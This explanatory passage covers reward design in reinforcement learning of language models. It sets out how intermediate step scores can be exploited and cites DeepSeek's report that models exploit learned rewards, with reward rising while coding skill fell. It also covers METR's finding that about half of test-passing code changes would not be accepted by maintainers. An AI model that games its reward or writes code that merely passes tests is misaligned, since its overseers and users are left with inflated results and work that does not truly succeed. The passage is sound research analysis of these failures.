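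Suppose the first three steps of a four-step solution score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95. Their rewards are 0.1, −0.15 and 0.95, which add up to 0.9, the score of the first step. Repeating the third step ten more times leaves the total at 0.9. The table shows accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, for a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 24.9% |
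| Correct answer only | 30.6% |
| Correct answer and raw step scores | 11.2% |
| Correct answer and clipped scores | 30.3% |
| Correct answer and Delta | 30.7% |
| Correct answer, clipping and Delta | 31.4% |

The 11.2% figure is from the first pass through the training data, and performance got even worse after that. The repairs stopped the collapse but improved little on the plain reward. Clipping and Delta together raised accuracy on MATH by 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points for five of the six models and lowered it by 0.4 points for the sixth.

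Delta resembles potential-based shaping in that the intermediate scores cancel, so going round in circles earns nothing, but it doesn't have the same guarantee. Potential-based shaping leaves only the potential of the starting state, here the question, which is the same for every solution. Delta leaves the score of the first step, which the model chooses. Suppose one opening scores 0.95 and leads to a correct answer 70% of the time, while another scores 0.35 and succeeds 80% of the time. If a correct answer earns 5, the first has an expected reward of 4.45 and the second 4.35, so training favours the opening that succeeds less often.

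Later steps have the same problem. The training algorithm credits each step only with rewards from that point on, but Delta subtracts a step's score from the reward of the step before it, which is too early to count against the step itself. Gao and colleagues show that each step except the last is therefore credited with its own score plus the reward for a correct answer. This gives the model a lasting incentive to write steps that the scoring network scores highly, as a style term would. The damage is limited because each step's score counts only once and can't exceed 1.

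DeepSeek avoided learned scores for reasoning problems because it had found that models learn to exploit them in long training runs. It used learned scores for general helpfulness, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's final training stage. In a test of the helpfulness score, the reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell.

### Code that passes the tests

For programming problems, DeepSeek determined the correctness reward by running the code against tests. The training problems included 8,000 bugs, mostly from real software projects. Tests can check what a program does, but they provide little evidence of whether another programmer could read or maintain it.

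METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares automated tests with the judgement of maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. METR, which evaluates AI models, used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source projects whose automated tests check a model's code changes. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written for 95 of the issues. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

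Maintainers don't always agree, so METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of these, so METR divided the models' approval rates by 0.68. A model with 34% approval would score 50%.

Even after this adjustment, success rates were on average 24 percentage points lower when based on maintainers' decisions than when based on the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. Maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

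Some of the rejected changes were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which is a matter of style. Others broke code elsewhere or failed to fix the reported problem, so the tests did not fully measure success either. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* warns that tests written for one fix may also reject other valid ones, although METR found this on only one of the 27 issues it checked.

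METR did not study how the models had been trained, so the gap can't be attributed to test-based rewards alone. The models also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a change after feedback. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the remaining problems. Improvements in code quality already accounted for most of the progress between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the study.

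Later models still had trouble with the hardest cases. Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026) describes a benchmark that the AI company Cognition published in June 2026, with criteria written by maintainers. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, met the acceptance standard on 13.4% of the hardest tasks.
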